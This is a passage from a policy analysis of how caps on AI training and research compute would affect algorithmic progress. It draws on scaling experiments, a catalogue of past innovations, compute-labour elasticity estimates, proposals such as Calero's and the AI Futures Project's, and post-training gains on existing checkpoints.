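Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested whether smaller improvements depend on scale. Josephson took part in this study, which is the source of the combined gain of 3.5 he reported. The team modified nanoGPT, a simple public version of GPT-2, and trained each variant for 50,000 steps at two sizes. They classified the first three methods in the table as independent of compute and the last two as dependent on it.

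| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The supposedly independent methods lost about half of their combined gain when the model roughly doubled in size. FlashAttention is a special case because it performs the same calculations with fewer slow transfers to and from a chip's memory. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes, but a ceiling measured in FLOP would not reflect this improvement because the number of operations stayed the same.

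Sparse attention lets each token attend to only some of the earlier ones, which matters most for very long texts. Ordinary attention has several parallel heads, each with its own record of earlier tokens, and multi-query attention makes all the heads share one record. Both methods look harmful in the smaller model and nearly neutral in the larger one. The true change may be bigger, because the reported gains of 0.93 and 0.96 in the larger model are probably too low. Both methods reached a lower loss there than the unmodified version, which by the team's own definition requires a gain of at least one.

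A laboratory that tried either method only at 50 million parameters would probably have dropped it. Testing a second model twice as large was enough to show the trend, but not to measure it. Extending the reported trend line for sparse attention to 1,000 times more compute gives a gain of more than 200, far above the 5 to 7 that the team derived from published results.

Multi-query attention is also weaker evidence than it seems that small models can hide an idea's benefits. It mainly makes trained models faster to run, and the 2019 paper that introduced it reported that a translation model generated each token in 3.8 microseconds instead of 46. Training speed and translation quality barely changed. Researchers could therefore measure the benefit on a small model, and it became more valuable later because companies were running much larger models for many users.

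Josephson says the largest advances need a lot of compute, which goes further than the paper he co-wrote. The paper classifies ideas by the scale at which their benefits become substantial, and it notes that researchers may first identify compute-dependent ideas in small experiments.

### Results that small runs get wrong

Some small-scale results shrink or reverse at larger sizes, and the best recent examples involve training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP and scored the models on fairly easy question-answering tests. Over the six years, better data gave the same gain as using 12 times the compute, and better recipes the same gain as 3.7 times.

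The benefit of data filtering measured on small models may not hold at frontier scale. A small model has little capacity, so careful selection of its training text helps a lot. A large model can learn from much more text of mixed quality, and strict filtering would force it to train on the same material repeatedly. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until using no filter works best. A developer who chose a filter using runs of 10^20 FLOP could therefore lose performance at 10^26. A series of runs below the ceiling would show this trend, provided that the reversal begins there.

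Patel and Han also think their runs were too small to show much of the value of newer recipes. Many changes since 2019 keep training stable or spread it across more chips, and they make little difference until a run is large enough to fail without them. Small runs may therefore give no trend from which to predict the benefit, because a small model's loss is the same with or without the change. One example is the problem with attention scores in Moonshot's mid-sized Muon run. Researchers can reproduce such problems in small models, but only after someone has encountered them.

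An idea would also have no measurable effect on a small model if it improved only abilities that appear in larger models, without lowering the loss. Porian and colleagues note that most of the abilities a language model shows without further training do not appear at the sizes they studied, and that predicting those abilities from small models is an open problem.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is the most important idea that may be impossible to judge on small models. Forethought thinks it probably produced the largest single leap in AI performance in recent years. The method strengthens whatever the model did when it solved a problem, so a model that never solves one learns nothing. Forethought cites reports that small models stop improving far earlier than large ones, but calls the evidence only suggestive. Nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute.

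Forethought also argues that larger experiments make scale-dependent ideas easier to recognise. A new method has to beat a baseline that others have tuned for years. A crude first version can do this easily if the method's true advantage is 1,000-fold, but poorly chosen settings might hide a twofold one. Under a ceiling, scale-dependent ideas would show smaller advantages, and finding them would depend more on judgement and careful tuning.

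Companies without a ceiling already lose some ideas that cannot be judged on small models. Sanderson and colleagues quote Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who said in 2025 that his researchers try many ideas at small scale, then take the promising ones to medium scale and on to larger experiments. An idea that harms small models fails at the first stage, however much compute the company owns. A ceiling would therefore hinder research mainly at the later stages, where a company tests ideas that already looked promising.

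## How many past advances would a ceiling have stopped?

The most direct evidence about what a ceiling would have stopped is Barnett's 2025 paper. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the researchers who introduced each one had used. He then counted how many would have been possible under a given limit.

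### How the catalogue works

Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were among the best open models when they came out, and their developers described the training in detail. Llama 3 builds on two earlier Llama models and DeepSeek-V3 on DeepSeek-V2, so Barnett covered all five. He included an innovation only if the developers had used it or cited it as the inspiration for something they used, so popular ideas that never reached these models are missing.

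For each innovation, he estimated the compute used by every model trained for the original paper and added up the results. The total includes ablations, which are tests that remove or change one part of a method at a time. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips in trillions of operations a second (TFLOP/s). An H100 provides about 1,000 TFLOP/s. Training all the models for the Transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight older Nvidia chips.

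| Innovation | What it does | Total FLOP | Hardware, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2015 | Splits text into common word fragments | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer, 2017 | Replaces step-by-step reading with attention | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO, 2019 | Divides the data needed for training among chips to save memory | Negligible | 50,000 |
| Tensor parallelism, 2019 | Splits individual layers among chips | 7 × 10^22 | 64,000 |
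| FlashAttention, 2022 | Computes attention with fewer slow memory transfers | 6 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| Multi-token prediction, 2024 | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 4 × 10^23 | Not reported |

Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Eight of the nine speed up a calculation without changing its result. Researchers can check such a method with a few training steps, although they may need a lot of chips. ZeRO's developers, for example, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. FlashAttention also leaves the result unchanged, but its total is higher because its developers trained models with it.

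### The count under the three ceilings

Barnett reports that a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have disallowed only about half of the innovations, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. Based on the list in his appendix, a ceiling of 10^21 FLOP would have allowed 18 of the 36, 10^22 would have allowed 24, and 10^24 would have allowed all of them.

These figures apply the ceiling to the total compute of all the runs in a paper. Barnett describes the limit in the chart as one on training runs, but each point is a paper's total. A ceiling on each run would have stopped fewer innovations, because a paper's total can exceed the limit even if none of its runs does. For the Transformer, the difference is small. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the larger of the two main models took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, more than half of the paper's total. In a study of scaling laws, which trains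 many models of different sizes, the largest run would be a much smaller share.

The catalogue doesn't give the size of each paper's largest run. The next table shows how the count changes if that run used a tenth of the paper's total compute, or if researchers used ten times as much compute as they reported, for example on failed runs.

| Ceiling | All published runs together | Each run separately, if the largest used a tenth of the total | All runs together, if the true total was ten times higher |
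|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 of 36 | 24 | 14 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 of 36 | 29 | 18 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 of 36 | 36 | 29 |

Even with errors this large, the lowest ceiling would block between a third and three-fifths of the innovations. Smaller errors have little effect. For example, if the largest run used half of each paper's total compute, the number of innovations that fit under the 10^21 ceiling would rise from 18 to 21.

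The result for hardware is less certain, because Barnett found figures for only 23 innovations. Fourteen of them used no more than the equivalent of eight H100s. Of the 13 without a hardware figure, 12 used more than 10^21 FLOP, so the missing cases are mostly compute-intensive ones. A hardware cap wouldn't necessarily have stopped these, since their developers could have run fewer chips for longer, but the delay could be long. The most compute-intensive paper in the catalogue, on multi-token prediction, would have taken about a year and a half on eight H100s.

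Eight of the nine innovations that exceed the hardware cap are ways to spread training over many chips, and the 10^21 ceiling would have allowed six of those eight. Together, the two limits would have allowed only 11 or 12 of the 36 innovations.

### Which advances the ceiling would have blocked

Some innovations in the count matter less to an agreement than others because they barely affect how much a model can learn from a fixed number of operations. Thirteen of the 36 are mathematically equivalent to older methods and mostly let developers finish a run sooner or fit a larger model on their chips. If an agreement caps training runs in FLOP, these methods do little to raise what a developer can achieve under the cap, although better ways to connect small clusters would make limits on hardware easier to evade.

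The lowest ceiling, 10^21, would have allowed 11 of the 13 equivalent methods but only 7 of the other 23 innovations, which change the model, its data or its training. It would therefore have stopped about 70% of those 23, compared with half of all 36 innovations, at least if inspectors counted whole papers. A ceiling of 10^22 would have allowed 12 of the 13 equivalent methods and 12 of the other 23.

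Weighting innovations by their benefit gives nearly the opposite result. Gundlach and colleagues attributed 72% of the gain they measured to the Transformer, one of the least compute-intensive innovations in the catalogue. The catalogue also includes three smaller improvements they tested, AdamW, rotary position encoding and SwiGLU, each of which used less than 6 × 10^20 FLOP. The Chinchilla paper accounts for another 16% of the gain and, at 10^23 FLOP, would have exceeded the two lower ceilings. DeepSeek's paper on mixture-of-experts models would also have exceeded them. Gundlach's team assigned that design a fixed gain of two, or about 8% of the total.

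By this measure, the 10^21 ceiling would have blocked roughly a quarter of the progress. The share rises to about a third if mixture-of-experts models gave a sevenfold gain, the lower of the two estimates that Forethought cites. Both figures depend heavily on the Transformer, which dates from 2017. Researchers today would be looking for the next improvement, and recent innovations have used much more compute.

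### Rising compute and a fixed ceiling

Among the 27 innovations that used more than negligible compute, FLOP per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. The computing power of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold a year. Performance per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more on experiments. Barnett calculates that if the trend continues, the median innovation that needs real training will use 10^24 FLOP by 2028, on the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s.

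A fixed ceiling would become stricter as a result. In 2028, half of these innovations would exceed even the highest of the three example ceilings. If a quarter of all innovations still needed negligible compute, about three in eight of all innovations would be over the limit. At the central growth rate, the typical total rises a hundredfold in five years, with a confidence interval of roughly four to seven and a half years. Barnett accepts that caps at the 2028 levels, which are 10 to 100 times below the compute of frontier models in 2025, may slow progress.

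Sorting the catalogue by date shows how quickly the lower ceilings lost room.

| Year of the innovation | Number in the catalogue | Allowed at 10^21 | Allowed at 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| 2020–2022 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 2023 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The innovations from 2024 may also have been valuable. DeepSeek-V3 performed at least as well as Llama 3.1 405B but took 2.8 million hours of chip time to train, compared with 30.8 million for Llama. Sanderson and colleagues treat this as a roughly 11-fold gain in efficiency, though they note that the two models were trained on different chips and differed in other ways.

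But the figures for 2024 probably exaggerate the change. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work, and DeepSeek produced five of the eight innovations from that year. A company that wants to use a new idea in its next large model has reason to test it on fairly large runs first. Ideas from outsiders that needed little compute take longer to reach a leading model, so many from 2024 could not yet appear in the catalogue. Muon, which Moonshot AI adopted only in 2025, is one example.

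The trend also shows how much compute researchers chose to use during a boom, which may be far more than they needed. Total operations rose along with the hardware available to them.

### What the catalogue leaves out

The published experiments are only part of the work behind an innovation. Barnett did not count failed runs or early exploration left out of the papers, and he suggested interviewing researchers to find out how much compute that work took. Three more recent accounts of model development give an idea of the scale.

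*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) measured the energy used by language models and by all the work before their final training. It found that development, including failed runs, took 82% of 8.34 million GPU hours. Development's share was 68.5% for pre-training and over 91% for every later stage. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that design and tuning took 71% of the compute for Moshi, a speech model, while debugging and failed runs took almost 14% and training the final models took less than 4%. Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of the research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

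These accounts cover the development of whole models, whereas the catalogue already includes published ablations, so its totals are probably too low by a smaller factor. The omission matters much more for a limit on a project's total compute than for a per-experiment ceiling. A laboratory could run a hundred failed experiments at 10^20 FLOP each without breaking a per-experiment ceiling of 10^21 FLOP.

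For a ceiling on single runs, the catalogue's more serious gap is later validation at larger scale. Barnett focused on the research that introduced an innovation, and follow-up tests often use far more compute. His figure for the Chinchilla scaling laws, 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, is less than a fifth of what DeepMind used to train the Chinchilla model, so it evidently excludes that run. The catalogue lists 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP for DeepSeek's tests of multi-token prediction, while training DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10^24. Under the 10^24 ceiling, DeepSeek could have developed the technique but not confirmed it in a model of that size. The catalogue also omits the compute used in the earlier research behind each innovation, which cumulative counting might include.

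The effects of two other omissions are harder to judge. Companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic rarely publish the methods behind their leading models. They run the largest experiments, so their innovations may need more compute than those in the catalogue, but outsiders can't check. Barnett also excluded post-training. In 2025 it generally used much less compute than pre-training, so he thought experiments on it might need less compute too. He doubted this would last as developers scaled up reinforcement learning.

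Barnett and his team present the paper as initial work, and no one seems to have published a replication or direct criticism of the catalogue by October 2026. Barnett's later paper on governments' ability to restrain AI doesn't update the figures. He proposed extending the catalogue to other open models and to post-training, and comparing the cost of each innovation with its compute-equivalent gain. Such work would be useful because the catalogue covers two model families and is small enough that moving one innovation across a ceiling changes the result by almost three percentage points.

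### How researchers would adapt

Counting past projects also assumes that researchers would have worked the same way under a ceiling. Barnett expects them to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, so he thinks his estimate overstates the effect of a ceiling. For example, Porian and colleagues reached nearly the same scaling formula as the Chinchilla paper with about a three-hundredth of the compute. But they already knew the Chinchilla result, and researchers who did not would probably have saved less.

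A lasting ceiling might also change which ideas researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past advances may have favoured large models partly because developers kept increasing their compute. With compute fixed for a long time, researchers might develop methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This hypothesis has not been tested directly, but Barnett makes a similar prediction. Such methods would be especially useful under an agreement that also capped training runs, because they would improve the models developers could still legally build.

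## Does a ceiling on each experiment slow research if their number is unlimited?

Researchers barred from running a large experiment can run many small ones instead. Money for chips and the time people need to design experiments and interpret results still limit how many they can run. How much a ceiling slows research depends on which of these is scarcer and on how well many small experiments can replace a few large ones.

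### How laboratories spend research compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs that produce released models. The rest, about $4.5 billion, paid for test runs of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The total is rough because it comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. OpenAI also spread its research costs over several years in its accounts, and Epoch assumed that $1 billion recorded there meant $2 billion spent in 2024. The cost of the final runs is uncertain too. For GPT-4.5, Epoch allowed for 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days.

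Two smaller Chinese companies showed a similar pattern when they disclosed their research spending as they went public in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put final runs at 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the operations performed is probably lower than their share of spending.

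Outsiders don't know how large the experiments were, so they can't calculate how much of the $4.5 billion a ceiling would have prohibited, but they can calculate how many permitted experiments the same money would have bought. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% of peak speed and $2 an hour, one dollar buys about 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP.

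| Size of each experiment | Compute cost of one | Number that $4.5 billion buys | Experiments per day for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | $2,200 | 2 million | 5,500 |
| 10^22 FLOP | $22,000 | 200,000 | 550 |
| 10^24 FLOP | $2.2 million | 2,000 | 5 or 6 |

Budgets have grown since. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If half of that went to experiments at the same prices, it would buy more than a million experiments of 10^22 FLOP, or about 3,000 a day. If each experiment took one researcher a day, the company would need about 3,000 researchers. Without AI to do some of this work, a company that kept to the two lower ceilings could run short of researchers before it ran short of chips.

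### Is research short of compute or of labour?

Economists describe this kind of question with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a firm can replace one input with another. Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute. A firm with an elasticity of 2 then uses four times as much compute per researcher, while a firm with an elasticity of 0.5 uses only 1.4 times as much. At an elasticity of zero, compute per researcher stays the same because each researcher needs a fixed amount, much as each taxi needs one driver. Inputs are called substitutes if their elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

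The difference becomes large when one input grows much faster than the other. The next table shows research effort as a multiple of its starting level, calculated using the standard formula with equal weight on compute and labour.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour, same compute | 1,000 times the labour, same compute | A quarter of the compute, same labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 0.58 |
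| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

If compute and labour are substitutes, a laboratory with enough AI researchers can keep increasing its research effort on the same chips, but if they are complements, extra labour soon stops helping.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in compute per employee with changes in the ratio of wages to compute prices, using 27 yearly observations. Their first model treats all research compute as one input and gives an elasticity of 2.58. Their second counts how many frontier-sized experiments a laboratory's research compute could run and gives −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable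 from zero.

The two models lead to different conclusions from the same history. Computing operations became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories used far more of them per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for labor. But the largest AI models grew so quickly that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as firms do when they can't replace an input.

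Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second model holds training compute constant, so research compute can't vary either, and the result depends entirely on changes in the number of employees. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The first estimate falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculate compute prices another way.

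The second model is more relevant to a per-experiment ceiling because it includes a multiplier for extrapolation. If researchers can reliably predict frontier results from runs a thousandth of the size, the same compute provides a thousand times as many useful experiments. Tom Davidson in effect claims that this multiplier is high when he replies to Josephson that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu add that extra labour can improve the design and choice of experiments, so a laboratory needs fewer of them. The sceptics answer that ideas must eventually pass a test that takes a lot of compute.

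Muon's history partly supports both sides, since small runs were enough for most of its development but did not reveal the runaway attention scores. The multiplier would also have to be very high under the lower ceilings, and rise every year that frontier runs keep growing. If an agreement also capped training runs, as MIRI's draft does, an experiment at the middle ceiling would stay at a hundredth the size of the largest legal run, and small experiments would be a much better substitute for large ones.

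Whitfill and Wu returned to the question with seven other economists, led by Tom Cunningham, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026). They now describe the 2025 results as inconclusive and say that nobody knows how people, AI systems and experiments combine to produce better methods. They ask how much each gain in AI capability raises the productivity of AI research, without assuming a formula for how the inputs combine. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips if one extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since the launch of coding agents, and they think it is rising.

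Below that threshold, a fixed number of people and chips makes slower and slower progress, because ideas become harder to find. This favours a limit on total research compute, which would hold one of those inputs constant. However, Cunningham's team lists human judgement, data and training compute as other possible bottlenecks. The 9% figure relies on engineers' reports of their own gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an October 2026 model of how AI replaces human researchers, leaves out experimental compute, so it can't settle the question either.

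### What AI agents change

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, for example by writing code, running it and deciding what to try next. Agents reduce the human labour that each experiment needs, but not the compute. They therefore make small experiments much cheaper but barely lower the cost of large ones, which is mostly compute.

Suppose a researcher takes a day, at a cost of $2,000, to set up an experiment and interpret the result, and an agent does the same work for $100.

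| Size of the experiment | Compute | Total with a researcher | Total with an agent | How many times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | $220 | $2,220 | $320 | 7 |
| 10^21 FLOP | $2,200 | $4,200 | $2,300 | 1.8 |
| 10^22 FLOP | $22,000 | $24,000 | $22,100 | 1.1 |
| 10^24 FLOP | $2.2 million | $2.2 million | $2.2 million | 1.0 |

On these numbers, a laboratory with agents could run seven times as many experiments of 10^20 FLOP for the same money, all of them far below the lowest example ceiling. With experiments of 10^22 FLOP it would gain almost nothing, because nearly all the cost is compute. Agents would weaken the lowest ceiling most, provided that very small runs are enough to judge the value of the ideas they test.

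Some useful work clearly fits this description. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose changes to algorithms shortened the training of a language model by 1%. Anthropic gives its models the task of speeding up code that trains a model. According to IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank), the models now do significantly better than people given the same amount of time. Small experiments suit this kind of work because a short run is enough to time the code. As with FlashAttention, however, a faster program doesn't necessarily use fewer operations.

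The agents may need far less of a laboratory's compute than their experiments do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company with automated research would use 5% to 10% of its compute to run its AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. This is only a projection, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI for their own research.

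The most detailed evidence on how much agents speed up research comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a figure of 1.9 for the company's benchmark index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

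METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and attributed about 80% of it to AI, though it considered that figure very uncertain. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants. If labour and compute were perfect complements, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies, cheaper labour could not have raised the pace. METR's finding is therefore evidence that limited labour was slowing Anthropic's research to some extent.

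The size of the effect suggests the opposite. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. By the formula in the elasticity table, 12 times the labour with the same compute gives 1.8 times the research effort at an elasticity of 0.5, close to the twofold speed-up. The match may be a coincidence, because Anthropic's compute was also growing and METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. In a more cautious estimate, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He based this on Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Others at METR disagree with him. Andrew O'Shei, a developer and teacher, argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that faster coding only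 moves the queue to the computing cluster, where every idea still needs a test.

METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would hold Anthropic back significantly over the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this, and its view had changed several times during the review. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, as AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

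According to IFP, public data from Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in the field as of August 2026. The METR figures include models that Anthropic had not released, which may explain the difference. They also describe a company that could run experiments of any size, so they don't measure how fast agents would make progress with only small experiments.

### Limits on total research compute

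A limit on total compute would work even if a laboratory split its research into very small pieces. Felipe Calero proposed one in June 2026, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, for use only if the risks become serious. The proposal would set a hard cap on the compute that each company may use for research and development in a year. It would also tax research compute just below the cap, at a rate that rises with use, with a threshold high enough to exempt small organisations. A cap on single training runs would serve as a backstop.

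Calero wants a cap on single runs because, without one, a company could use its whole research allowance on one enormous model. A dishonest company could also record research as service to customers, but a single giant run is harder to disguise that way than thousands of small jobs. He therefore treats the cap on single runs as a secondary control and the limit on total research compute as the main one. But he accepts that some discoveries need large runs, such as models that reason at length, which he thinks no amount of research compute would have produced at the scale of GPT-2. On that view, the cap on single runs would slow some research by itself.

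A cap alone would limit research regardless of its value. The tax would let companies still do their most valuable research by paying more, and it would raise revenue. Its effect would fade as better methods made each unit of research compute worth more to companies. Calero would also raise a company's cap if it had an approved safety case, a documented argument that it could manage faster progress safely. He would count every operation, including those in failed runs, and compare this count with the company's total compute minus what it used to serve customers.

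Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a more detailed plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on 18 November 2026. Companies would first record every job on their chips, including its user, chip type and chip-hours. They would then classify each job by purpose, convert the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and publish the percentage of compute used for each purpose. An independent auditor would check the percentages. In principle, the same records could help an inspector enforce a ceiling on single experiments.

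The second step is to move compute away from capabilities research, which makes models more able. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts this research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. Safety research and misuse monitoring also receive more. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress as AI improves itself) by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to prepare a lasting agreement. They published the plan quickly and have little confidence in any single detail.

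The plan counts compute that runs AI agents for capabilities research as part of that research, so it would limit both experiments and automated labour. A per-experiment ceiling leaves a company free to run as many agents as it likes. But the plan caps a share of compute, so the amount allowed rises as a company's total compute grows. Moving from 64% to 15% cuts research compute to a little under a quarter of its previous level. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a company's own compute grew as fast, 15% of it would equal the old 64% after about 15 months. Calero's cap is an absolute amount and would not rise unless regulators raised it.

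### The case against limits on the total

The main objection to the AI Futures plan is that someone has to sort capability work from safety work, which is the same difficulty a content rule has. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define capabilities research crisply, and they would count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. A strict reading would put much safety research under the cap, while a lenient one would let companies relabel ordinary research as safety work. Calero avoids this choice by counting all research, but an auditor still has to separate research from serving customers. Companies can blur that distinction too, since a model's conversations with customers can become training data for the next model. Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure has a separate entry for such data.

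In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested a way to reduce the need for sorting. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, and publish the code and results of that research. A company that used the 25% to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies would not want to use their best code in work that rivals could read, and safety research on outdated code may be less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a 5% minimum for safety research, and raise it only if the research improved safety without advancing capabilities much.

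Calero raises several other problems himself. A company could divide itself into several legal entities, each with its own cap. Published research and leaks between companies would still help everyone, so a limit on each company might not slow the field much. The cap would restrict only the leaders, so followers could catch up, which worsens some risks. The cap would also leave some progress unused, which companies could exploit when it ends.

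The AI Futures Project objects to a constant percentage for a different reason. Such a limit gains time mostly while AI systems are still fairly weak, and the group would rather gain it later, when the risk is higher and better models can help with safety research. It would prefer limits based on independent assessments of each company's risk, though these depend more on judgement and would be easier for a hostile government to abuse.

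IFP is more sceptical of slowing research in general, because faster progress may bring new medicines and economic growth. It would restrict only specific kinds of automated research, and only once they passed thresholds that analysts had set in advance. That approach requires even finer distinctions between subjects than the AI Futures plan does.

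## What can be done cheaply with a model that is already trained?

A researcher who starts from a finished model doesn't have to repeat the computation used to train it. Suppose a company trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and someone who has the weights trains it further with 10^21 FLOP. That person ends up with a modified frontier model while staying within the lowest example ceiling. Starting from scratch, 10^21 FLOP is roughly enough to train GPT-2.

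A checkpoint also weakens the argument that a ceiling would hide ideas that depend on scale, because anyone who has a large model can test an idea on it. This works only for changes made after pre-training. A new network design still requires training a new model, which is fully subject to the ceiling.

### Three ways to change a trained model

Fine-tuning takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, the same as pre-training, but uses far fewer tokens. If the model above has 300 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 28 trillion tokens, 10^21 FLOP is enough to fine-tune it on about 560 million more, or about 110,000 worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each.

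Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains two narrow grids for each large grid of weights. The product of the two narrow grids serves as a correction to the large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, which has 16.8 million numbers, two grids of width 32 add only 262,000. The number of operations falls much less, from about six to four per parameter per token, because every token still passes through the whole model.

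LoRA mainly saves memory. At 16 bits each, the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 1,340 gigabytes, slightly more than 16 H100s can hold, and ordinary fine-tuning needs several times that for its working data. At 8 bits the weights take up half as much, which leaves room for a LoRA correction. LoRA therefore makes little difference to a ceiling measured in FLOP, but it could allow a very large model to be fine-tuned on the 16 chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored.

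In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times. Generating the attempts and learning from them both use compute, so the total depends mostly on the number and length of the attempts.

### Estimates from 2023

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic estimate of what such methods achieve. It collected published results for techniques applied after pre-training and calculated the compute-equivalent gain of each, meaning the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Most gains were above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

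| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, share of original training | Cost of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: the model learns to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Verification: a second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Chain of thought: a prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
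| InstructGPT: training on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on these tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Fine-tuning Toolformer took only about 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

These gains are specific to certain tasks, as the figures for InstructGPT show, while more pre-training improves a model in most areas. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. They also left open how far the gains add up when developers combine techniques, and how model size affects the gains. Many techniques work only on sufficiently large models, so a frontier checkpoint might benefit more than the models in the survey.

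The percentages don't carry over directly to a larger model either, because the compute needed for fine-tuning depends on the size of the model and the number of examples, and a model with more pre-training doesn't necessarily need more examples. One per cent of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the two lower ceilings, but fine-tuning a model pre-trained with that much compute might take less than 1 per cent.

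### DeepSeek-R1

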